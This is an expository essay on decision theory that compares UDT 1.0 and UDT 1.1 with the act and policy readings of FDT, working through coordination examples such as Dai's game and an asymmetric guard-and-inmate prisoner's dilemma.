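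She would avoid the mistake if she believed that her two answers always match, since answering "$20" would then get her $20 and answering "$10" only $10. But with the same belief she would fail in Dai's game, where copies whose answers match get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, she doesn't need a belief about how her answers are correlated, because each policy specifies both.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version without a coin or a simulation. Someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases her memory of the choice, tells her that this is the second time, and asks again. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.0, as with the coin, she presses red if she thinks the probability of green on the other occasion is below one third.

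If the two requests looked exactly alike to her, she would press green under UDT 1.0 as well, because a single output would control both presses. So the trouble arises because she receives different inputs and the best output for one depends on her output for the other, not because she acts twice.

The two versions of UDT agree when a policy's expected utility is a sum of contributions, one for each response, provided the agent does not treat one response as evidence about another. In the shopkeeper's town, for example, leaving the umbrella behind after "rain" adds the same amount whatever the agent does after "dry", so she can find the best policy one response at a time. She cannot do this in the coin example, because saying "$20" after heads is worth $20 or nothing depending on what she says after tails.

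### Did UDT 1.0 need fixing?

McAllister argued in a forum discussion that a UDT 1.0 agent can win Dai's game if her designer gives her a suitable mathematical intuition. On input "1", this intuition assigns probability 1 to number 2 returning B, and on input "2", it assigns probability 1 to number 1 returning A. Number 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so she returns A. Number 2 returns B for the corresponding reason. McAllister concluded that finding an agent who plays correctly does not require moving to UDT 1.1.

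Nesov, who had introduced counterfactual mugging, called this cheating. A designer can make the agent do anything, even the worst possible act, by choosing a suitable intuition, so the example does not explain why she would choose a good one. In his view, the mathematical intuition should be a general algorithm that derives its probabilities from the world program. He did not see how such an algorithm could be certain of the other copy's output when the description of the game leaves it open.

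McAllister then proposed three conditions on an acceptable intuition, none of which refers to the right answer. The intuition must predict with certainty what follows from each output. The agent must get the utility she expects. And if someone changed one copy's output and left the other's alone, the result must match what the intuition predicted for the changed output. McAllister checked the possible cases and found that an agent wins Dai's game with any intuition that meets these conditions.

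The three conditions in effect require each copy to predict the other correctly and give the best response, so the two outputs form an equilibrium. That is enough in Dai's game, where the only equilibria without randomising are the two winning pairs. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would suffice for other games, and they do not suffice in the coin example. An agent who is certain that she would say "$10" after the other result, and therefore says "$10" after this one, satisfies all three conditions but misses the better payoff.

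In another forum discussion, one participant said that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable, and denied that it is about selecting the best one. This participant had in mind agents who rely on proofs instead of probabilities. Under UDT 1.0, such an agent looks for a proof that she will get a certain utility if all instances of her with the same input act in a certain way.

In the participant's example, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons, and an experimenter tells each which button to press. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Alice cannot easily prove what she would get by obeying, because Bob may have received a different instruction and so a different input. If she instead considers the policy of obeying any instruction, she can prove that it leads to $500.

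The other participant replied that obeying is better anyway, unless Alice thinks it makes Bob less likely to obey. If Bob obeys with a fixed probability b, obeying is worth 100 + 400b dollars to Alice and disobeying is worth 100b. Her difficulty under UDT 1.0 therefore comes from insisting on a proof. In the coin example, an agent can go wrong under UDT 1.0 even when she uses probabilities. Both policies that give matching answers are equilibria there, so she needs a way to choose between them.

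Dai thought the game pointed to a larger problem. His fix is simple only when all the agents share the same code and preferences. He had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach fair outcomes by considering how their choices are logically correlated. The game made him doubt this, because considering those correlations had not been enough even for copies with a common goal.

He later gave a harder game in which two agents differ only in their preferences. If they choose the same option, they get nothing. If they choose different options, one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on who chose which. He saw no principled way for them to settle on one of the two good outcomes. Ranking mappings does not help, because each agent ranks a different mapping first.

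### What it costs to choose a whole policy

An agent that searches directly for the best policy has to compare all of them. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor 2024), a series of posts on turning UDT into something a computer might run, considers an agent who chooses among |A| acts at each of n steps and can make |O| observations at each step. She may have to respond to about |O|ⁿ histories, so the number of policies is roughly |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ. With two observations, two acts and five steps, she has 31 possible histories and about 2.1 billion policies. With ten steps, the number of policies has 308 digits.

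No shortcut works for every environment. The opening post of *UDT1.01* points out that, for any policy, there could be an environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that policy and punishes her for any deviation. The agent also needs to know what each policy would lead to. UDT 1.1 includes this information in the prior without explaining how she got it.

Demski and colleagues also consider UDT 1.1 unrealistic, because nobody can build a powerful agent by fixing all its responses in one enormous computation. They study when an agent would not want to rewrite her own decision procedure. An agent following UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite hers if her payoff depends only on her outward behaviour.

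Their first proof for UDT 1.0 needs the additional assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts must also look at least as good as hers when she judges that act separately. The coin example violates this assumption if r is below one third, because always saying "$20" is the better policy but "$20" looks worse after either result. Without some such assumption, the agent would have a reason to modify herself to follow UDT 1.1.

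Demski and colleagues nevertheless prefer to work with UDT 1.0. An agent following it considers each response while still uncertain about the others, as any realistic agent must. A further proof replaces the additional assumption with strong assumptions about how the agent reasons about herself. For instance, she must be able to estimate how good a later choice will be as accurately as if she already knew what she would choose.

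Diffractor also returns to something like UDT 1.0, but has the agent improve her policy in small steps. She starts with a guess about what she does in various situations. In her current situation, she asks whether making an act slightly more likely would raise her expected utility, and if so, she shifts towards that act.

In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and nothing if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals her own probability p of fighting. Her expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which is highest when p is one quarter.

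This method doesn't solve the coin example. Suppose the agent says "$20" with probability r after either result and chooses separately each time. Her expected payoff is 20r² + 10(1 − r)², which is lowest when r is one third. Small improvements therefore lead her to "$20" if she starts above one third and to "$10" if she starts below it. Diffractor deliberately sets aside this kind of coordination between branches, hoping that a policy that small steps can't improve will usually be good enough in practice.

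The series also raises a difficulty for any theory in which an agent plans all her responses beforehand. To choose a policy, she has to estimate its consequences. She learns these estimates by thinking, and Diffractor calls them *unplanned observations*. She could try to plan her responses to them too, but that would make the table of responses much larger, and filling it in would require further estimates. So in FDT, the results of the agent's own calculations are another kind of information to divide between P and x.

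*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* proposes that the agent use different beliefs for different effects of her act:

| Effect of the act | Beliefs she uses |
|---|---|
| On what happens from now on | her present beliefs |
| On what has already happened, as when a driver predicted whether she would pay | those of the past self whom the prediction affects |
| On other branches, as in counterfactual mugging | those of her latest self who did not yet know how things would turn out |

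The proposal also has the agent correct for mistakes that an earlier self expected her to make. She gives weight to her earlier selves' views but isn't bound by them, so she may break a promise made when one life was at stake if the whole world is at stake now. She therefore updates for some purposes and not for others.

The same post reduces how much the agent needs to know. She tracks how each response affects her expected utility and ignores the details of how it affects every other situation. With two observations, two acts and ten steps, she needs on the order of 2,000 numbers, down from 2 million in an earlier version that already assumed a simplified environment. Diffractor promised that the eighth of ten posts would contain a full algorithm, but by December 2025 the series index listed only five posts.

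### Which version FDT resembles

Demski and colleagues write the two versions of UDT in a form close to equation (4) of the FDT paper:

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π*(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax_π E(u | π* = π)

Here o is the observation, u is utility, π* is the agent's own policy, and E is the expected value under her prior. Equation (4) and the prior-act reading of FDT have the same form as the line for UDT 1.0, except that Yudkowsky and Soares use an intervention instead of conditioning. The policy reading, which rests on their footnotes, has the same form as UDT 1.1, with the same exception.

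On LessWrong, UDT 1.1 is derived from evidential decision theory in two steps. The first is to stop conditioning on the observation, which gives UDT 1.0. The second is to choose a policy instead of an act, which gives UDT 1.1. An agent could take either step without the other. The table shows what the agent does if she supposes a different output or policy and then, where she updates, conditions on what she has seen. In the coin example, r is below one third.

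| | Coin example | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, chooses an act | says "$10" | refuses |
| Updates, chooses a policy | says "$20" | refuses |
| Uses the prior, chooses an act (UDT 1.0, equation (4)) | says "$10" | pays |
| Uses the prior, chooses a policy (UDT 1.1, the footnotes) | says "$20" | pays |

The coin example depends only on whether the agent chooses acts or policies, whereas counterfactual mugging depends only on whether she updates. In the coin example, an agent who has seen heads and updated on it still needs her simulated answer to match, so she still does better by choosing both answers together. MacDermott and colleagues found it difficult to construct problems in which an agent who has updated acts differently if she chooses a policy, but the coin example seems to be one.

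Writers often conflate not conditioning on observations with choosing a policy. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* defines an updateless agent as one who chooses a policy from a standpoint before the observation. By that definition, a follower of UDT 1.0 would not be updateless, even though she never conditions on her observations.

Soares knew about policy selection well before he and Yudkowsky published equation (4). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named it as one of two recent insights in the field, alongside reasoning about what would follow if a function had a different output. Even so, a participant in the discussion about reachable equilibria complained that FDT had "mystifyingly" dropped Dai's fix and gone back to the original UDT. The participant was right about the printed formula but overlooked the footnotes.

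Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that, as far as they could tell, choosing a policy matters only in multi-agent dilemmas. Dai's game is such a dilemma if the copies count as separate agents. The game with the red and green buttons is harder to describe that way, because it involves one agent who makes two choices and cannot remember either one when making the other.

Under equation (4), an agent in the coin example who expects to say "$10" after tails will also say "$10" after heads unless her graph links the two answers. She makes this mistake even though she hasn't updated on the coin. In equation (4), Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the observation but don't take the separate step of having the agent choose a whole policy.

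## The guard and the inmate: a test with assigned roles

In the coin example, an agent can follow equation (4) and get $10 when she could have had $20. The LessWrong user jackmastermind made a more serious charge in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025), that an agent following FDT will not cooperate even with her own copy when the two have different roles. If so, FDT fails a test that Yudkowsky and Soares set for its rivals. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they criticise CDT for advising its followers to stop using it in future dilemmas.

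### The argument that both defect

Someone copies a deterministic agent and makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, at random, becomes the guard and the other becomes the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they cannot communicate. The inmate's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

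The guard always gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position. Otherwise the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose the agent learns that she is the guard. Under equation (4), she sets the variable FDT(P, G, guard). Her twin's act comes from a different variable, FDT(P, G, inmate), and neither variable affects the other in jackmastermind's graph, so she takes her twin's act as given. Defecting gains her 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4. An agent who knew about the game beforehand would want to cooperate in either role, so she would not want to follow FDT.

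Neither output determines the other, even though the same agent produces both, because a function can consistently return one act for guards and another for inmates. Both outputs might depend on some deeper computation, C. Even then, jackmastermind answers, FDT tells the agent to intervene on her output and not on C. Setting the guard's output therefore leaves C and the inmate's output unchanged.

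If this argument works, it also applies to games with equal payoffs. The twins in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma sit in separate rooms, and if one room has green walls and the other blue, they too have different observations. Whether FDT recommends cooperating with a twin would then depend on whether their walls were the same color.

### Whether the argument assumes updating

After reading the paper, jackmastermind was "a little unclear whether FDT is totally updateless", because equation (4) does not condition on x but the general formula for expected utility includes it. In the post, jackmastermind assumes that FDT assesses outcomes updatelessly, since FDT's problems would otherwise be worse, but writes in the summary that FDT updates and UDT does not.

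The commenter Menotim replied that the policy version in footnote 7 solves the problem, and that the simpler versions of FDT and UDT share the fault. jackmastermind agreed, and proposed adding a policy variable that all the individual outputs depend on, then ranking its values without updating. A note on the post now limits its conclusion to the formulation in the paper. The post's author was still disappointed that the paper had not used the policy version, which seemed "a pretty critical distinction".

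Both of them assumed that an agent following equation (4) as printed would defect, but she defects only if she has already updated on her role.

Before the agent learns her role, she has an even chance of being the guard. Under equation (4), she keeps using that probability afterwards. When she sets the output for "guard", she therefore has to count two cases. In one she is the guard, and the output controls her own act. In the other she is the inmate, and the same output controls her twin's act. Averaging her payoffs over the two cases gives:

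| Output for "guard" | If inmates cooperate | If inmates defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 | (−4 + 5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Defect | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 | (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5 |

For the guard's output, cooperating is better by 3 if she would cooperate as the inmate, and by 1 if she would defect. The same figures hold for the inmate's output, so she cooperates in both roles without needing to assume any connection between the two outputs.

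jackmastermind did not condition on the role explicitly, but counted only the guard's payoffs, which has the same effect. The sentence in the summary about FDT updating is thus exactly what the argument needs, and it conflicts with the assumption in the body of the post.

Yudkowsky and Soares also average this way in their smoking lesion problem, where the agent cannot tell which of two decision functions she has. They multiply the $1,000 benefit of smoking by p, the prior probability that the function she is setting controls her act. The only difference in the prison game is that an output that does not control the agent's own act controls her twin's.

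None of the three comments on the post makes this point. Another LessWrong user, SMK, came close to it three years earlier in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022). SMK suggested that players in an asymmetric game might cooperate if they were updateless about which side they were on, and compared this to John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who asked what social arrangements people would choose if they did not know their position in society. SMK described the solution as a policy with an instruction for each side. In the prison game, the agent can also reach the solution by choosing a single act, if she averages over the sides.

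Choosing a policy would not help her if she had updated. An agent who is certain that she is the guard ranks the four policies by the guard's payoff alone. The best is "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", which is worth 6, so she defects. Her twin, certain of being the inmate, prefers the reverse policy and defects too. The policy version leads to cooperation here because it uses the prior:

| | Acts | Policies |
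|---|---|---|
| Updates on her role | defects | defects |
| Uses the prior | cooperates | cooperates |

The agent cooperates only if her prior, P, leaves her role uncertain. If P includes "I am the guard" as background, she defects under equation (4). She cooperates in both roles if her prior probability of being the guard was between 20% and 80% and she correctly predicts what she would do in the other role.

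### A harsher prison

Different payoffs make jackmastermind's conclusion correct for equation (4). Suppose that anyone who cooperates alone loses 4 more than before, so that a lone guard gets −8 and a lone inmate −9. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the averages are now:

| Output for "guard" | If inmates cooperate | If inmates defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5 | −0.5 |

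If the agent expects that she would defect as the inmate, she now does better by defecting as the guard. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so an agent who expects to defect in both roles will do so, and she has no reason to change either response alone. She cooperates as the guard only if she thinks there is at least a one in six chance that she would cooperate as the inmate. An agent who chooses a policy compares all four combinations of responses and cooperates in both roles, for an average of 3.5.

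As in the coin example, an agent who chooses acts can get stuck at a combination of outputs that she could improve on only by changing both at once. The original prison game has no such combination.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents following FDT always act as they would have precommitted to act. In the harsher prison, an agent who expects to defect in both roles would bind herself beforehand to cooperate in both, because that raises her average from −0.5 to 3.5. Without that binding, she still defects under equation (4). Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, so far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that its followers would not want to replace it. This game looks fair by their standard, since the outcome depends only on what the agent would do in it. The stability claim is therefore safer for the version in their footnotes than for equation (4).

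### Is a simulation another agent?

The harsher prison is consistent with footnote 16's claim that choosing policies matters only in multi-agent dilemmas, because it has two players, the guard and the inmate. In the coin example, only one person chooses, but her payoff also depends on a simulation of her, so the example is harder to classify.

The paper gives some support for counting the simulation as an agent. In their discussion of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent in effect has "a 'twin' inside the predictor's mind". But if such a twin is enough to make a dilemma multi-agent, then Newcomb's problem and all the blackmail cases are multi-agent too, and the footnote rules out very little.

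If we instead count agents by their separate interests, the coin example has only one agent, because the simulation has no interests of its own, and the example contradicts the footnote. The two copies in Dai's game would also be one agent, because they share a payoff. Whoever offers the money could also work out the agent's other answer without a simulation, by studying her code. It would be odd if that changed the number of agents, since her payoffs and best policy would stay the same.

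The game with the red and green buttons has no simulation or predictor. To defend the footnote, we would have to count its one forgetful player as two agents because she acts at two times. Economists do sometimes model a person's earlier and later selves as separate players in a game. But "multi-agent" would then mean little more than that the value of the agent's response to one observation depends on how she responds to others, which is the condition that matters in all these cases.

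Footnote 7 also says that the choice between acts and policies makes no difference in the paper. That seems right for the problems Yudkowsky and Soares work through formally, but it is doubtful for two examples in their conclusion.

In one case, an agent can pay $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and she gets $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a member of a group of FDT agents will vote because she knows the others reason as she does. If all ten have the same input x, a single output controls all ten votes. But real voters have different names and live in different places. If those facts are part of x, each voter sets only her own output, and if she expects even one of the others to stay at home, she expects her own vote to achieve nothing. Averaging over which voter she might have been does not help, because she would still be adding only one vote. The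 policy "vote, whoever I am" is worth $999,000 to each of them if it governs all ten.

In the other example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values each skipped visit at $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if today's decision does not differ in any relevant way from tomorrow's, she should assume that she will keep going if she goes today. But x in equation (4) is her observation history, which will be longer tomorrow, so on a strict reading each visit has its own variable. If she needs 36 visits, going to all of them costs her $36,000 and brings $1,000,000. But if she expects to skip the other 35, she loses $1,000 by going today and gains nothing.

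To get the intended answers, one has to either leave the voters' names and the gym-goer's past visits out of x or let the agent choose a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the inputs match without saying how to decide which differences are relevant. They make a similar assumption in footnote 15, where someone has a copy of the FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They say the agent will always lose this game, which is true if she and the copy receive the same input. If their inputs differ, she can win with a policy that assigns a different act to each input.

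### Twins with slightly different algorithms

The guard and the inmate compute the same function with different inputs. SMK considers a case where the functions themselves differ slightly. Neither player there observes anything before choosing, so the difficulty is about subjunctive dependence and affects all three readings of FDT.

Real agents can't carry out the calculations that UDT or FDT requires, so they have to approximate them, for instance by sampling some of the possibilities or using rules of thumb. Two agents will probably do this differently. SMK represents their approximations as separate variables, which both depend on the ideal theory but not on each other. When one agent intervenes on her own output, the other's stays the same, so both agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

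An agent who conditions on her output can still cooperate, because her own cooperation is evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. With the payoffs in the 2017 paper's twin dilemma, she cooperates if she thinks that, whichever act she chooses, the other agent is more than 50.05% likely to choose the same. SMK therefore prefers a version of updateless theory that conditions on outputs, like the evidential formula that Yudkowsky and Soares put in a footnote. SMK grants that the version using interventions is thought to do better in Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion.

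Some published arguments for FDT have stronger conclusions than equation (4) supports. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the FDT agent cooperates because her twin is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". SMK could find no explanation of why a close approximation is enough, although Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs a theory of algorithmic similarity. MIRI wrote that two agents who know they are both following FDT will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because they run the same decision procedure. But P and G are inputs in equation (4), so two followers of FDT with different beliefs or goals set different variables, just as the guard and the inmate do.

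The calculator comparison helps only partly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two calculators can differ in design and still give the same answers, so an agent can share a function with someone whose brain or code is different. But SMK's two agents sometimes give different answers, so they do not compute the same function.

#### Possible repairs

The two agents might use exactly the same approximation. SMK thinks this is too unlikely to matter, since there may be infinitely many approximations and the smallest difference is enough to prevent cooperation. How likely a match must be to justify cooperating depends on the payoffs. In the 2017 paper's twin dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth $999,000 more to each agent than mutual defection, while defecting against an independent player gains only $1,000, so a chance of just over 0.1% that the agents share an algorithm is enough. With the guard's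 payoffs, an agent who knows her role would need a chance of between a third and a half that her opponent's choice is tied to hers.

Perhaps both agents can follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including this one, and approximate it elsewhere. SMK replies that they would then have to classify exactly the same problems as simple. This reply assumes that a decision theory is one enormous table of situations and acts, and that the agents share a variable only if whole sections of their tables match. Under equation (4), the agent sets her output for a single input, so it is not clear why the rest of the table should matter. The reply is a bigger problem for the policy reading, where she sets her responses to all observations together.

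An agent might also act as though she were the ideal theory, on which the other agent's approximation depends. SMK doubts that this works either. If each agent expects the other to imagine herself as the ideal theory and cooperate, each can try to take advantage by defecting. Agreed conventions for approximating a theory would make the two algorithms more alike, but SMK thinks the conventions would have to be implausibly precise to make the algorithms identical, especially if one agent has more computing power. Conditioning may fail too, if the agents developed from different starting principles and their choices are only weakly correlated.

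One reader objected that SMK takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. The reader sees the variables as practical tools for modelling what happens when an agent decides, and thinks different agents may reasonably draw them differently. The 2017 paper is already flexible in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model is imperfect, its dependence on the agent's function is "weakened, but not eliminated", and they draw an arrow that holds 99% of the time. An agent could draw a less reliable arrow to a twin who usually reasons as she does.

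SMK accepts something like this for predictors. If Omega approximates the agent, its prediction depends on her function, and there is a good case for one-boxing. But when two agents each approximate an ideal theory, neither models the other. The choices could match equally often in both cases, and neither equation (4) nor the footnotes specify whether the agent should treat the two cases differently.

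Averaging over roles could also help here, if the agent might equally have been running either algorithm. Her choice of output for one algorithm would then also apply when the other player runs it. With the paper's payoffs, if the other algorithm cooperates, cooperating would be worth an average of $1,000,000 and defecting $500,500. If it defects, cooperating would be worth $500,500 and defecting $1,000. SMK considers being updateless about which player has more computing power, but doubts that an agent would give enough prior probability to having been on the other side. The agent might also have to give up her best methods of calculation. In the prison game, a random draw decides who is the guard, but agents do not normally get their algorithms by random draw.
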